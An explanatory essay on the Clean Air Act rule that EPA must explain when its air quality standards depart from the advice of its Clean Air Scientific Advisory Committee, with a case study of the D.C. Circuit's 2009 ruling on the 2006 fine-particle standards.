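# The duty to explain when EPA departs from its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee

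## How EPA sets air quality standards and what its science committee does

The National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) are legal limits on how much of certain pollutants outdoor air in the United States may contain. The Administrator, who heads the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets them under the Clean Air Act after receiving advice from the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), an independent group of scientists. The advice does not bind the Administrator, but if a proposed or final standard departs from it in an important respect, EPA must give its reasons. A federal court can send the standard back to EPA if those reasons are inadequate.

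The Clean Air Act gives each state three years after EPA issues or revises an air quality standard to adopt a plan for meeting it, and the plan must include enforceable limits on emissions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), Justice Antonin Scalia called the standards and the provision they are based on the engine of nearly the entire title of the Act that contains them.

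### From a listed pollutant to a final rule

The EPA Administrator first lists pollutants that come from many or varied sources and that, in the Administrator's judgment, contribute to air pollution likely to endanger health or welfare. Six are now listed: carbon monoxide, lead, oxides of nitrogen, ozone, particulate matter and sulfur oxides. For each, EPA must publish "air quality criteria", which describe what scientists know about the pollutant's effects. The criteria are not themselves limits, but EPA must base the standard on them.

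For a newly listed pollutant, EPA proposes a standard when it issues the criteria. All six pollutants already have standards, so EPA mostly reviews them. In 1977, Congress told the Administrator to complete a thorough review of the criteria and standards every five years and revise them as appropriate. EPA does not always meet that deadline. It opened one ozone review in 2000 and finished it in March 2008, on a timetable it had accepted in a consent decree. The Administrator may also revise standards early, and the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that an early revision does not require the full five-year review.

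EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency's Process for Reviewing the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) sets out the usual course of a review. EPA first calls for new studies and writes a plan, on which it consults CASAC and the public. Its staff then prepare up to three assessments:

- The science assessment gathers and weighs the research. For each possible effect, staff place the evidence in one of five grades, which run from "causal relationship" down to "not likely to be a causal relationship". They also identify the groups at greater risk than the general population.
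- The risk and exposure assessment estimates what would happen to people, or to plants and ecosystems, if the air just met the present standard or some alternative. For ozone, EPA has modelled how many days children with asthma would spend breathing concentrations above certain benchmarks. Staff can skip this step and rely on the previous review's figures if the new evidence would not improve on them.
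- The policy assessment draws on the other two and sets out the range of options that staff think the evidence supports.

CASAC reviews drafts of all three, and the public can comment on them. The Administrator then proposes a decision, which may be to leave the standard unchanged. The White House budget office and other agencies generally review the draft proposal for about 90 days, and EPA must note in the public file any changes made during this review. EPA then publishes the proposal with its reasoning, takes comments for 45 to 90 days, usually holds a hearing, and issues a final decision that answers every significant comment.

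Commenters often send EPA studies that appeared too late for the science assessment. EPA reviews these only provisionally, to see whether they would change the scientific conclusions enough to reopen the criteria. If not, it leaves them for the next review because CASAC has not reviewed them. In effect, the Administrator can safely rely only on evidence that the committee has reviewed.

Challenges to the standards go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Opposing sides can challenge the same standards. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a case about the 2008 ozone standards, Mississippi and several industry groups thought the limits too strict, while other states and environmental and health groups thought them too lax. The judges ask whether EPA's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" rather than weighing the studies afresh. In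 practice, they check that EPA considered the relevant factors and rationally explained how it got from the evidence to its conclusion.

### Primary and secondary standards

Each pollutant has two kinds of standards. A primary standard protects public health, and the Administrator must set it at the level "requisite" for that purpose while "allowing an adequate margin of safety". Public health includes the health of sensitive groups, such as people with asthma, but not that of the single most sensitive person in such a group. A secondary standard protects public welfare, which includes crops, soils, wildlife, buildings and visibility. The Administrator must decide when an effect on welfare is adverse to the public, because slower growth in some tree seedlings, for example, is not necessarily a public harm. EPA can make the two standards identical, as it did for ozone in 1997 and 2008.

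The Supreme Court in *Whitman* read "requisite" to mean sufficient, but not more than necessary. A standard can therefore be unlawful because it protects too little or because it is stricter than protection requires. The margin of safety accounts for inconclusive evidence and for hazards that research has not yet found. When EPA chooses a margin, it considers how severe the effects are, how many people are sensitive and how uncertain the evidence is, but it treats the choice of method as a policy matter for the Administrator.

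The Administrator may not consider cost when setting the standards. *Whitman* arose from EPA's 1997 revisions of the ozone and particle standards, which trucking associations, other businesses and three states challenged. They argued, among other things, that a very strict standard could close whole industries and impoverish the people who depend on them, which would harm those people's health, so EPA should consider cost when setting a standard meant to protect health. Scalia accepted the premise as "unquestionably true" but rejected the conclusion. He wrote that Congress had known of the danger and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for instance by letting EPA waive deadlines for plants whose operation was essential to public health. Congress had also explicitly told EPA to consider cost in many other provisions, so he found it implausible that it would have granted the same power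 over the most important standards through words as modest as "requisite" and "adequate margin".

EPA may not consider costs when it sets a standard, and the Supreme Court said in a footnote that proof EPA had secretly done so would be grounds for striking the standard down. States can consider costs afterwards, when they decide which sources must cut their emissions and by how much. An Administrator who thinks the scientists' recommended level is too expensive therefore cannot cite cost when explaining why EPA rejected it, and must either find a reason in the health evidence or adopt that level.

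The rule against considering costs still holds. In November 2025 EPA, under a new Administrator, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own 2024 standard for fine particles, partly on the ground that the agency had ignored costs. The court refused on June 26, 2026. It also rejected an argument that EPA must consider whether areas can attain a standard, and a suggestion that it might consider costs when first deciding whether to revise one.

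### Why the evidence does not fix a number

Scalia described EPA's task as finding the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lowering it by a margin of safety and setting the standard there. That is fairly straightforward for a pollutant that is harmless up to some known concentration, but ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, particles 2.5 micrometres or less in diameter) have no such known threshold. The challengers in *Whitman* called them "nonthreshold" pollutants, which do some harm at any concentration above zero, and argued that Congress had therefore given EPA no principle for choosing a standard. The Court replied that judgments of degree are a normal part of executive work and that the Constitution does not require Congress to say exactly how much is too much.

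EPA describes the evidence as a continuum. At the upper end are concentrations at which scientists generally agree that harm is likely. As concentrations fall, the likelihood and size of the response become less certain, but the research does not identify a level at which the danger stops. EPA also does not read the Clean Air Act as requiring a standard without risk. The Administrator therefore has to choose a level along the continuum, and may not use cost to choose it. The choice depends on how far to trust the studies at low concentrations, which is at least partly a scientific question, and on how much risk to leave in place, which is not a scientific question.

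For example, two Administrators considered much of the same research within four years and reached different decisions on the annual PM2.5 standard. In 2020 the standard was 12 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), and CASAC could not agree on whether to change it. The Administrator took the average pollution level reported in each of a group of American studies that had found associations with harm, and averaged those figures. The result, 13.5 µg/m³, was above the existing standard, and he kept it. In 2024 his successor instead looked at the lowest long-term average in the key studies, 9.3 µg/m³, and set the standard just below it, at 9 µg/m³.

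By then, the evidence and the committee had changed as well as the method. There were new studies, some with better controls for confounding, and CASAC, now with mostly new members, agreed unanimously that 12 µg/m³ was too high. (Two people sat on the committee for both reviews, and one of them had earlier favoured keeping 12.) But the members disagreed on the new limit. A majority recommended 8 to 10 µg/m³ and a minority thought 10 to 11 sufficient, so the top of the overall range was more than a third higher than the bottom. I think one can't expect much more from the science here than agreement that the old limit was too high and a range of options for the new one.

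The D.C. Circuit upheld the choice of 9 µg/m³ without holding that it was the only permissible level. In the earlier *Mississippi* case, challengers had argued that if "requisite" means neither too much nor too little, only one level can be requisite at a time. The court answered that the challengers were assuming a scientific certainty that does not exist in the field. Several levels may be lawful on the same evidence, so the main thing a court can examine is the Administrator's reasons for choosing one.

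### How a standard is written: ozone over eight hours

EPA defines each air quality standard by four elements: the indicator (which substance to measure), the averaging time, the form (the statistic to calculate from the measurements) and the level. For example, in 1997 EPA adopted a primary standard for ozone, a gas that forms when other pollutants react in sunlight. The indicator is ozone itself, and the averaging time is eight hours. To calculate the statistic, EPA takes the highest eight-hour average at a monitoring site for each day of the year, finds the fourth-highest of those daily figures, and averages the fourth-highest figures from three years. The level was 0.08 parts per million (ppm) in 1997, and EPA lowered it to 0.075 ppm in 2008.

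Suppose a monitor's four highest daily readings in one year are 0.091, 0.084, 0.079 and 0.073 ppm. EPA uses the fourth-highest, 0.073 ppm, as the figure for that year and ignores the three higher readings. If the other two years are similar, the site meets a standard of 0.075 ppm, although people nearby breathed more than that on three days each year. If EPA used the second-highest reading instead, the same air would fail the 0.075 ppm standard. Changing any of the four elements can make a standard stricter or weaker, and CASAC's advice may concern any of them.

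### The committee

Congress created CASAC in the same 1977 amendments that introduced the five-year reviews. The Administrator appoints its seven members, who by law must include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one representative of state air pollution agencies. Congress named no category for the other four seats. Academic researchers typically hold most of the seats, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026), but Administrator Lee Zeldin chose none when he filled the vacancies in March 2026.

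CASAC's seven members cannot cover all the toxicology, epidemiology, exposure modelling and plant science that a review calls for, so EPA's Science Advisory Board staff usually recruit a larger panel of specialists for the pollutant to work alongside them. EPA sends the panel each draft assessment with "charge questions", such as whether the draft is technically sound and what the panel thinks of the policy options in it. The panel discusses the draft in public and writes a report. The seven CASAC members, who alone officially advise EPA, then join a public meeting, ask for clarifications and revisions, and vote on whether to adopt the report as their own.

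CASAC sends its advice to the Administrator in a letter from the chair. Attached are answers to the charge questions and comments from individual panel members, so readers can see where members disagree. The letter on the draft policy assessment matters most because it recommends what the standards should be. The statute sets CASAC's five-year deadline about a year before the Administrator's, so the committee makes its recommendation before EPA has proposed anything.

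Congress also told the committee to identify gaps in the research, advise on how much of a pollutant comes from natural sources, and warn of adverse health, social, economic or energy effects from different ways of meeting the standards. Industry has more than once cited this last task as evidence that EPA must consider costs when setting the standards. The Supreme Court read it as a way to help the states, which have to choose among control measures. EPA does not ask the committee for economic advice in these reviews.

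According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), which prepares analyses for members of Congress, CASAC's panels worked for nearly thirty years with little notice. EPA staff would revise the science and policy documents, often several times, until the scientists were satisfied and issued a "closure letter". Until 2006, the committee then withdrew and left the choice of standard to the Administrator.

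## What the statute requires EPA to explain

The Administrator can reject CASAC's recommendation but must explain why. This requirement comes from section 307(d) of the Clean Air Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Administrative proceedings and judicial review*. Paragraph (3) covers proposed rules, and paragraph (6) covers final rules.

### The wording

When EPA proposes a standard, it must publish a "statement of its basis and purpose" that summarises its data, the methods it used to obtain and analyse them, and its main legal interpretations and policy considerations. The same requirement covers many other EPA rules, including limits on vehicle emissions.

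The statute also requires EPA to set out or summarise any pertinent findings, recommendations or comments from CASAC or the National Academy of Sciences, and to say where to find them. If the proposal "differs in any important respect from any of these recommendations", EPA must also explain why.

The duty to summarise is broader than the duty to explain, because it covers findings and comments as well as recommendations. Suppose CASAC finds that ozone harms some people at 0.065 ppm but recommends a standard of 0.070 ppm, and EPA adopts 0.070. EPA must summarise the finding, but on the wording of this sentence it need not explain why it did not act on the finding, because it followed the recommendation.

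EPA must explain an important difference from "any" recommendation, so an Administrator who accepts the committee's level but rejects its averaging time must explain the choice of averaging time. A standard stricter than CASAC advised needs an explanation as much as a weaker one does. Congress did not define "important", but a different level or averaging time can change which places meet the standard, so EPA would struggle to call either unimportant.

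Paragraph (6) requires the final rule to carry a statement "like that referred to in paragraph (3)". In *Mississippi*, the D.C. Circuit read those words as applying the whole duty again to the final rule. This matters because EPA can move further from CASAC's advice between the proposal and the final rule. In 2007 EPA proposed an ozone standard in the range of 0.070 to 0.075 ppm. The bottom of that range matched the top of CASAC's recommended range, but the final standard was 0.075 ppm.

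EPA must also give reasons for any major change from its own proposal, and it may not base the final rule on information missing from the docket, the public file for the rule.

Judges will normally see only part of the docket. Section 307(d)(7) limits the record for judicial review to listed materials, chiefly EPA's two statements, the supporting data, the public comments and EPA's replies. Drafts that EPA sent to the White House budget office, and other agencies' written comments on them, must go into the docket but are not on that list. The docket might therefore show that another agency had pressed EPA to reject CASAC's number, while the court would be examining the reasons EPA published. EPA's lawyers also cannot supply a better reason later. In *Kentucky*, the D.C. Circuit restated the general rule that a court must confine itself to the grounds on which the record shows the agency acted.

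### What Congress had in mind

The duty dates from the 1977 amendments that created CASAC. The D.C. Circuit quoted at length from the House committee's report on the amendments (H. Rep. 95-294) when it interpreted the duty in *Mississippi*. By 1977, outside experts had been reviewing the scientific basis for air quality standards for nearly ten years, and the committee wanted a body that would continue to do so. It cited the need for more research, the importance of the standards and the continuing controversy over them. It also wanted "continued independent scientific review" of how EPA exercised its judgment, and expected CASAC to advise Congress as well as the Administrator.

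The House committee described CASAC's "main function" as assessing the effects of air pollution on health and the environment, and it expected members with expertise in fields such as toxicology, epidemiology and clinical medicine. The statute goes further and also tells CASAC to recommend standards. A recommended standard includes some view of how much risk is tolerable, so CASAC's advice can mix science with policy, and the court in *Mississippi* had to decide how EPA must respond to each.

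According to the House report, CASAC's views were also to go into the rulemaking record and therefore "to be considered by the courts in reviewing the Administrator's action or inaction". Judges in these cases regularly say that they are not chemists, biologists or statisticians. With the committee's advice and EPA's reply in the record, they can at least check whether the reply addresses the advice, which is much easier than deciding for themselves what a study of lung function proves.

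### In what sense the advice is presumptive

Section 307(d) does not create a presumption in favor of CASAC's recommendations, meaning a rule that treats them as correct until someone disproves them. EPA does not have to prove the committee wrong to depart from them, and the committee need not accept EPA's reasons.

The D.C. Circuit presumes that EPA's action is valid as long as EPA presents a rational basis for it. The court stated this presumption in *American Trucking Associations v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), its ruling after the Supreme Court sent the *Whitman* litigation back to it. Challengers who think a standard is too weak carry what the court later called a "heavy burden" and must show that the evidence as a whole required a different decision.

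The existing standard has no presumption in its favour either. In *Mississippi*, the state and its industry allies wanted EPA to justify the 2008 ozone standard by comparison with the 1997 one. The court refused to require this, partly because the 1997 standard might have been a mistake.

If EPA departs from CASAC's advice, it must explain why, and the challengers must then persuade the court that the explanation fails. Any agency must rationally connect the evidence to its choice, but the court in *Mississippi* described section 307(d)(6) as an "added layer of stringency". A court can therefore fault EPA for leaving the committee's advice unanswered, and it need not decide whether the committee was right.

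EPA's decision is much easier to defend in court when the Administrator follows CASAC's advice. In 1997 EPA replaced its one-hour ozone standard with an eight-hour one, as CASAC's panel had unanimously recommended. Industry challengers argued that EPA had not shown the old standard to be inadequate. The court in *American Trucking* said the challengers "cannot seriously expect us to second-guess" EPA on this point, citing the evidence, its own deferential standard of review, and the rule that EPA must either follow CASAC's advice or explain why not.

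The committee's advice is presumptive only in the loose sense that the Administrator may choose something else but must explain why in writing and defend the reasons in court. Agreement with the committee is useful evidence that EPA acted reasonably, but EPA must still explain the standard as a whole.

### When EPA has departed from the advice

EPA's duty to explain arises when its rule differs from a CASAC recommendation. The difference is easy to see when CASAC recommends one number and EPA picks another, but the committee's advice is often less definite.

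The duty to explain constrains the Administrator less when the committee recommends a wider range. In 2006 all 23 members of the ozone panel recommended a primary standard from 0.060 to 0.070 ppm. EPA chose 0.075, a clear departure, and acknowledged that this was above the range. A standard of 0.070 would have been the weakest the panel recommended, but it would not have differed from the advice on the level.

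The 1997 ozone standard is a useful test because the panel agreed on an eight-hour averaging time but not on a level. According to *American Trucking*, ten members gave an opinion on the level. Eight favoured 0.08 ppm or higher, and the other two endorsed EPA's whole range of 0.07 to 0.09 ppm and said the final choice should be a policy decision. EPA chose 0.08 ppm. Industry challengers claimed that most of the members who gave an opinion had wanted a higher, less strict level.

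The court called the lack of consensus "hardly dispositive". It asked only whether EPA had reached 0.08 through reasoning, and did not treat committee members' individual preferences as a recommendation that EPA had to rebut. That fits section 307(d)(3), which refers to recommendations "by" the committee.

The members' opinions still counted as evidence. EPA had rejected 0.07 ppm partly because no member advocated it, and the court held that EPA could give that fact "significant weight". So even members who disagreed about 0.08 and 0.09 could help EPA defend its refusal to go lower. The two who endorsed the full range had arguably accepted 0.07 as a possible standard, but the court did not count this as advocating it. I would not rely too much on the head-count, because the court was more convinced by the lack of clinical studies testing people at concentrations below 0.08 ppm.

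The same ruling upheld EPA's daily PM2.5 standard of 65 µg/m³, which environmental groups had challenged as too weak. EPA had proposed 50 in 1996, and it placed 65 at the upper, weaker end of the range that its staff and most CASAC members recommended. The court applied the ordinary test of rationality and did not ask whether EPA had departed from CASAC's advice. An Administrator who stays inside the range but goes against most members' wishes probably owes no separate explanation under section 307(d)(3). EPA must still summarise the members' pertinent comments, which challengers can then quote.

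If CASAC cannot agree, as on the annual PM2.5 standard in 2020, EPA may have no committee recommendation to depart from. The duty to explain is harder to apply when the committee splits into a majority and a minority, as in the 2024 review. When EPA chose 9 µg/m³ in that review, industry challengers complained that it had not sufficiently explained why it rejected 10, the only level in both the majority's range (8 to 10) and the minority's (10 to 11).

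In *Kentucky*, the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's explanation that it wanted people in the most polluted places to breathe air cleaner than the lowest average in the key studies. The court did not require EPA to choose the level on which the two groups overlapped. While discussing a different argument, it also said that the Administrator had "adopted the recommendation of the CASAC", which suggests that a majority's view can count as the committee's.

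The remark leaves open whether EPA would have had to explain choosing 11. If the majority speaks for CASAC, 11 would have been a departure that EPA had to explain, but it would have been within the advice if that includes every level any member found acceptable. The first reading seems better to me, since the second would let one dissenting member release EPA from the duty.

Section 307(d) applies to the "promulgation or revision" of a standard, so an Administrator who keeps an existing standard could argue that the duty to explain does not apply. That reading would defeat much of the duty's purpose, because the House committee wanted courts to consider CASAC's views when they reviewed inaction too. EPA issued its 2020 decision to keep the PM2.5 standard as a final rule.

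The D.C. Circuit has also enforced the duty in such a case, after EPA left the annual PM2.5 standard unchanged in 2006 against CASAC's advice. The court later summarised its ruling in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), saying that EPA had failed "adequately to explain its reason for not accepting the CASAC's recommendations".

### How challengers can attack the explanation

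Congress did not say how detailed EPA's reasons must be, so courts have set the limits. Two early cases upheld EPA's standards and show how much discretion the agency has. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit found substantial evidence for an ozone standard of 0.12 ppm. The court also held that attainability, technological feasibility and the ratio of costs to benefits were irrelevant, so EPA's explanation need not discuss them.

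The second case concerned EPA's 1987 standards for particulate matter, which the court generally upheld, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1990). The judges in *American Trucking* relied on that decision when industry groups argued that EPA had to identify a safe level or an acceptable amount of risk before setting a standard. The 1990 court had rejected the idea that EPA must establish a measure of acceptable risk every time and, because the data were so uncertain, had declined to make EPA explain what risk it considered tolerable. EPA must describe in words the standard it is applying, but it does not have to quantify the risk that remains. This makes a departure easier to defend, because EPA can say that the evidence for a lower limit is too weak without saying how strong it would have to be.

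Someone who thinks EPA has failed to explain a departure must wait for the final rule to sue, because the U.S. Code bars earlier appeals on procedural points. Challengers then have sixty days from the rule's publication to file in the D.C. Circuit. Section 307(d)(9) gives them two main ways to present the complaint.

Challengers can argue that the standard is arbitrary because EPA has not rationally explained how it got from the evidence and the advice to its decision, or that EPA failed to follow the procedure required by law in paragraphs (3) and (6). The procedural argument is harder to win, though it looks more direct, because the failure to follow the procedure must itself be arbitrary or capricious. Under section 307(d)(8), the error must also be serious and central enough to create a "substantial likelihood" that EPA would otherwise have issued a significantly different rule.

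Suppose CASAC recommends 0.070 ppm and EPA adopts 0.075 with a single sentence about uncertainty. Challengers who call the standard arbitrary need to show that the sentence is not a rational explanation, but not what EPA would have done if it had written a better one. Challengers who allege a procedural error have to show that a proper explanation would probably have led to a different standard, and EPA can answer that the Administrator would have chosen 0.075 anyway. If courts applied this stricter test to every poor explanation, the duty to explain would do little to constrain an Administrator who had already decided.

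In *Mississippi*, the challengers argued that the ozone standard was arbitrary and that EPA had violated its duty to explain its departure from CASAC. The D.C. Circuit addressed the arguments separately. On the duty to explain, it examined whether EPA's reasons satisfied the statute and did not ask whether better reasons would have changed the level of the standard. That is some evidence that the stricter test does not govern inadequate explanations, although the court did not say so.

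On either route, challengers can normally raise in court only an objection that someone made "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. If EPA first departs from the advice in the final rule, after comments have closed, the U.S. Code lets the objector ask EPA to reconsider. EPA must do so if the objection is of central relevance to the outcome, and the objector can go to court if EPA refuses. The rule stays in effect in the meantime unless EPA or the court suspends it, for no more than three months.

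## The 2006 fine-particle standards: an explanation that failed in court

EPA's first standards for fine particles, adopted in 1997, limited the annual average to 15 µg/m³ and the daily level to 65. In 2006 EPA cut the daily limit to 35 but kept the annual one at 15, although most of CASAC's particle panel had advised 13 to 14. Morton Lippmann, who had chaired CASAC in the 1980s and served on its particle panel, described this in *Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) Recommendations* (2006) as the first time EPA had proposed a standard outside the committee's recommended range.

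EPA published several pages explaining why it disagreed with the committee's advice, but in 2009 the D.C. Circuit found some of the agency's main reasons inadequate.

### What the panel advised and how EPA answered

The 22-member panel combined the seven members of CASAC with fifteen added experts. In June 2005 a majority agreed that EPA should tighten both the annual and the daily standard, as the Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee noted in a letter to the Administrator that August (CHPAC, 2005). Most of the panel favoured an annual level of 13 to 14. Two members instead thought the science could support any level from 12 to 15 and that choosing a level within that range was a policy decision.

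One of the panel's worries was cities where pollution is fairly high all year but seldom spikes. Suppose a city averages 14.5 µg/m³ over the year and almost never exceeds 30 on any one day. It meets an annual limit of 15 and a daily limit of 35, so it doesn't have to clean up its air, even though EPA has nearly halved the daily limit. Only a lower annual limit would require it to cut pollution.

EPA's own staff also proposed an annual limit below 15, but said the Administrator, Stephen Johnson, could keep 15 if he lowered the daily limit to the middle or lower end of a range from 25 to 35. Johnson kept 15 and set the daily limit at 35, the top of that range, so he rejected CASAC's advice without meeting his staff's condition for keeping 15.

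EPA published its proposal in January 2006, and in March CASAC asked Johnson to reconsider. He answered in the final rule, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2006).

CASAC relied mainly on EPA's risk assessment, which estimated how much illness and death would remain under different standards and predicted less of both at annual levels below 15. According to Lippmann, the committee accepted that the estimates were uncertain. It went no lower than 13 because it thought the uncertainty grew rapidly below that level. Johnson gave the uncertainty more weight. The underlying studies had not settled whether fine particles become harmless below some concentration, and if one assumes they never do, the model will always predict that a lower standard is safer.

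The committee also cited three studies of short-term exposure, from eight Canadian cities, Phoenix, and Santa Clara County, California. The researchers had found signs of harm, including deaths in the Canadian cities, where the long-term average was only about 13 µg/m³. EPA did not dispute these findings, but Johnson thought it "more appropriate" to base the daily standard on studies of short-term exposure and the annual standard on studies of long-term exposure.

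CASAC's remaining claim was that long-term exposure does harm at or below 15 µg/m³. Johnson reasonably complained that the committee had not named the studies it relied on, so he could not tell where his reading differed from theirs. EPA can respond only to the reasons it receives, and a committee's advice is easier to reject when it leaves them out.

Johnson based his choice mainly on two American studies of long-term exposure and deaths, the Harvard Six Cities study and one by the American Cancer Society. The average concentration across the cities was 18 µg/m³ in the first study and 17.7 in an extended version of the second. Because the evidence in such studies is strongest near the average, where most of the data lie, he concluded that a limit of 15 was low enough. He was "not prepared" to assume that the risk continued well below those averages.

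CASAC wrote again on September 29, 2006, shortly after Johnson signed the rule. It questioned whether he had fully considered its advice, according to Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009). The letter drew press coverage, but the D.C. Circuit declined to consider it because it was not in the record when EPA made its decision. If CASAC wants a court to consider its objections, it has to make them before the Administrator signs.

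### Why the court rejected EPA's use of the short-term studies

Thirteen states, the District of Columbia, the American Lung Association and two environmental groups challenged the standards, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's summary of *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. Farm and livestock groups also sued because they thought the rules on coarse particles were too strict.

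The D.C. Circuit said it owed EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within the agency's expertise, but it still found that EPA had not justified setting the annual standard without using the studies of short-term exposure. EPA had relied on the claims that studies of long-term exposure were sufficient for setting the annual standard and that the daily standard would by itself protect people from short-term exposure.

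On the first claim, EPA initially argued that it had followed CASAC's advice. It said its approach came from the staff paper, which set out EPA staff's recommendations, and CASAC had called a draft of that paper "scientifically well-reasoned". The court rejected this argument because CASAC had directly opposed keeping the annual limit at 15, and the staff had wanted a lower daily limit if EPA did keep it there.

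That left EPA's statement that long-term studies were more appropriate for setting the annual standard and short-term studies for the daily one. The D.C. Circuit accepted that long-term studies might be the most relevant to an annual limit. But EPA had never claimed that the short-term studies were irrelevant, and the court faulted its answer to CASAC for not explaining why it could disregard evidence of harm in places where the air was already cleaner than the annual standard required.

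EPA had also abandoned its 1997 approach of using short-term studies to set the annual standard. It explained that the long-term studies available in 1997 had been too weak to rely on and that better ones had since appeared. But the court pointed out that EPA had also reasoned in 1997 that an annual limit would probably reduce the combined risk from short and long exposures more reliably than a daily one. Having better long-term studies did not address that reason. The court said it would defer to a reasonable new policy judgment, but EPA had to explain it.

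EPA's lawyers also argued in their brief that the short-term studies showed no extra protection from an annual standard. The court refused to consider this reason because EPA had not given it when making the rule.

The second claim, about the daily standard, had a more practical weakness. To meet the standard, a state must keep the seventh-highest daily reading of the year, averaged over three years, at or below 35 µg/m³. EPA agreed that reducing pollution on the worst days would not be enough to protect people, because harm occurs across a broad range of concentrations. But it predicted that states' efforts to do so would also lower pollution on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles.

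But the document EPA cited for those two cities attributed the improvement to controls on larger particles and other pollutants. The D.C. Circuit required EPA to explain plausibly why controls on fine particles would have the same effect, though not to understand exactly why pollution had fallen on ordinary days. The prediction also did not apply to cities that already met the daily limit and had no worst days to reduce, and CASAC had pointed out such cities to EPA in 2005.

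### Children and other vulnerable groups

The court also objected that EPA had relied mainly on studies of adult deaths to set the annual standard, although a primary standard must protect sensitive groups as well as healthy adults. CHPAC (2006) had warned during the rulemaking that the proposal lacked an adequate margin of safety and that EPA appeared not to have considered children's health adequately or explicitly.

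The most important evidence was a study of children in Southern California by James Gauderman and colleagues, who linked long-term exposure to fine particles with slower growth in lung function. The average concentration in the study areas was about 15 µg/m³. EPA called the findings important but set them aside because no other study had measured lung growth over time and this one covered only one part of the country. EPA's staff had thought the study supported an annual limit of 13 µg/m³ if given appreciable weight.

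The challengers said that an older study of children in 24 North American cities supported Gauderman's. EPA answered that the older study had measured lung function only once, rather than tracking its growth, and that the association was not statistically significant below 15 µg/m³.

The D.C. Circuit thought EPA had given too much weight to the difference between the studies. Each was far from conclusive alone, but EPA's own scientific review had considered them together and found fairly strong evidence of harm to children's lungs. The judges said this seemed to be the only reasonable reading of the evidence. They also noted that children breathe in more pollution for their body weight than adults do, which EPA accepted, and doubted that studies of adult deaths could show that 15 micrograms per cubic meter was safe for children.

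EPA had also said in its proposal that older people and people with certain heart or lung diseases were at greater risk. It did not explain in the final rule how a limit of 15 would adequately protect them.

CASAC had little to do with this part of the ruling. The committee had not mentioned Gauderman's study in its advice on the annual level, and EPA had cited the committee's lack of objection to defend its view. The court still faulted EPA for dismissing relevant evidence without a good reason.

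### Where EPA's reasons were good enough

EPA won the dispute over the risk assessment, even though the assessment was the main basis for CASAC's recommendation. The challengers cited its figures. If fine particles are harmless below 7.5 µg/m³, it predicted 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under EPA's standards, and an annual limit of 12 µg/m³ might prevent about 80% of them. Both CASAC and EPA's staff considered the assessment reliable enough to use.

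The D.C. Circuit nevertheless let EPA set the assessment aside. EPA had explained that the result depended on an assumption about thresholds that the underlying studies could not settle, and that the assessment magnified uncertainties in those studies. EPA had declined to base the 1997 standard on a similar assessment for similar reasons, and the court had upheld that decision.

The court also upheld EPA's reading of the two main studies of long-term exposure. The challengers pointed out that the studies showed harm in years when average concentrations were below 15 micrograms per cubic meter. But people who fell ill in those years might have been harmed by dirtier air they had breathed long before. The researchers had said that the effects of old and recent exposure were hard to separate, so EPA could reasonably choose a limit somewhat below the long-term averages.

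EPA therefore did not need to persuade CASAC, or even its own staff. On the risk assessment, it identified what was wrong with the evidence and why this mattered for the choice of standard. On the short-term studies, it agreed with the findings but said they should be addressed through the 24-hour standard rather than the annual one. The first explanation is much better, even though EPA rejected CASAC's advice in both cases.

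The court sent the annual standard back to EPA but left it in force, since a weak standard protected people better than none.

### Visibility: a standard without a target

Fine particles also cause haze, which harms public welfare and so falls under the secondary standard. EPA's staff and most of the panel recommended a limit of 20 to 30 µg/m³, averaged over four to eight hours around midday. Humidity also reduces visibility but tends to be lowest at that time, so a midday average better measures the haze that particles cause.

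The recommendation was based partly on studies in which people judged whether the views in photographs or simulated images were acceptable. Most participants accepted views with a visibility of about 40 to 60 kilometres. EPA agreed that a midday average had "strong technical merit" but thought the evidence about people's preferences was too subjective and uncertain to use. It made the secondary standards identical to the primary ones, with no midday limit.

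The D.C. Circuit rejected this because EPA had never decided how much visibility the public needed. The Clean Air Act requires a secondary standard to specify a level of air quality that is "requisite to protect the public welfare", and the court held that EPA must identify a target before it can judge whether a standard is sufficient. The court did not decide whether EPA could reject the target of 40 to 60 kilometres, and EPA might have been free to choose and defend a lower one.

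EPA had instead compared its standard with the recommended one by counting counties. It estimated that 27% of counties with monitors would fail the new primary standards, while 24% would fail a midday standard of 30 µg/m³. Because more counties would have to clean up their air under its standard, EPA concluded that its standard protected visibility at least as well.

The midday standard that EPA used was at what CASAC had called the "lenient" end of the recommended range. The same table included six other options within the range, which between 47% and 85% of counties would have failed. EPA did not explain why it had ignored them.

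Counting the counties that fail each standard would have been a poor method even with a fairer comparison. Different counties can fail each standard even when the totals are similar, and the totals do not show how much clearer the air would be in any county. CASAC had warned EPA in March 2006 that the similarity was "a numerical coincidence", and the staff had attached cautions to the tables. EPA had also left out humidity, although it had accepted that a midday standard would account for it better.

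The visibility ruling is harsher than the ruling on the annual standard. EPA had failed to explain either choice well enough, but for visibility it had also skipped a step that the statute requires.

### Coarse particles: EPA's clearest win

EPA won every challenge to its standards for coarse particles, which are between 2.5 and 10 micrometres across and include dust from construction, farming and mining. It had first proposed a limit that excluded air dominated by rural dust. Lippmann reported that CASAC objected, saying it "neither foresaw nor endorsed" an exemption for all agricultural and mining sources. Almost all public comments also opposed the idea. EPA dropped the exemption and kept its existing daily limit of 150 µg/m³ for all particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10).

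Farm groups argued that rural dust was harmless. The D.C. Circuit answered that they had mistaken uncertainty about the dust's danger for certainty that it was safe. EPA had some evidence that rural dust could be harmful, and the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to be cautious.

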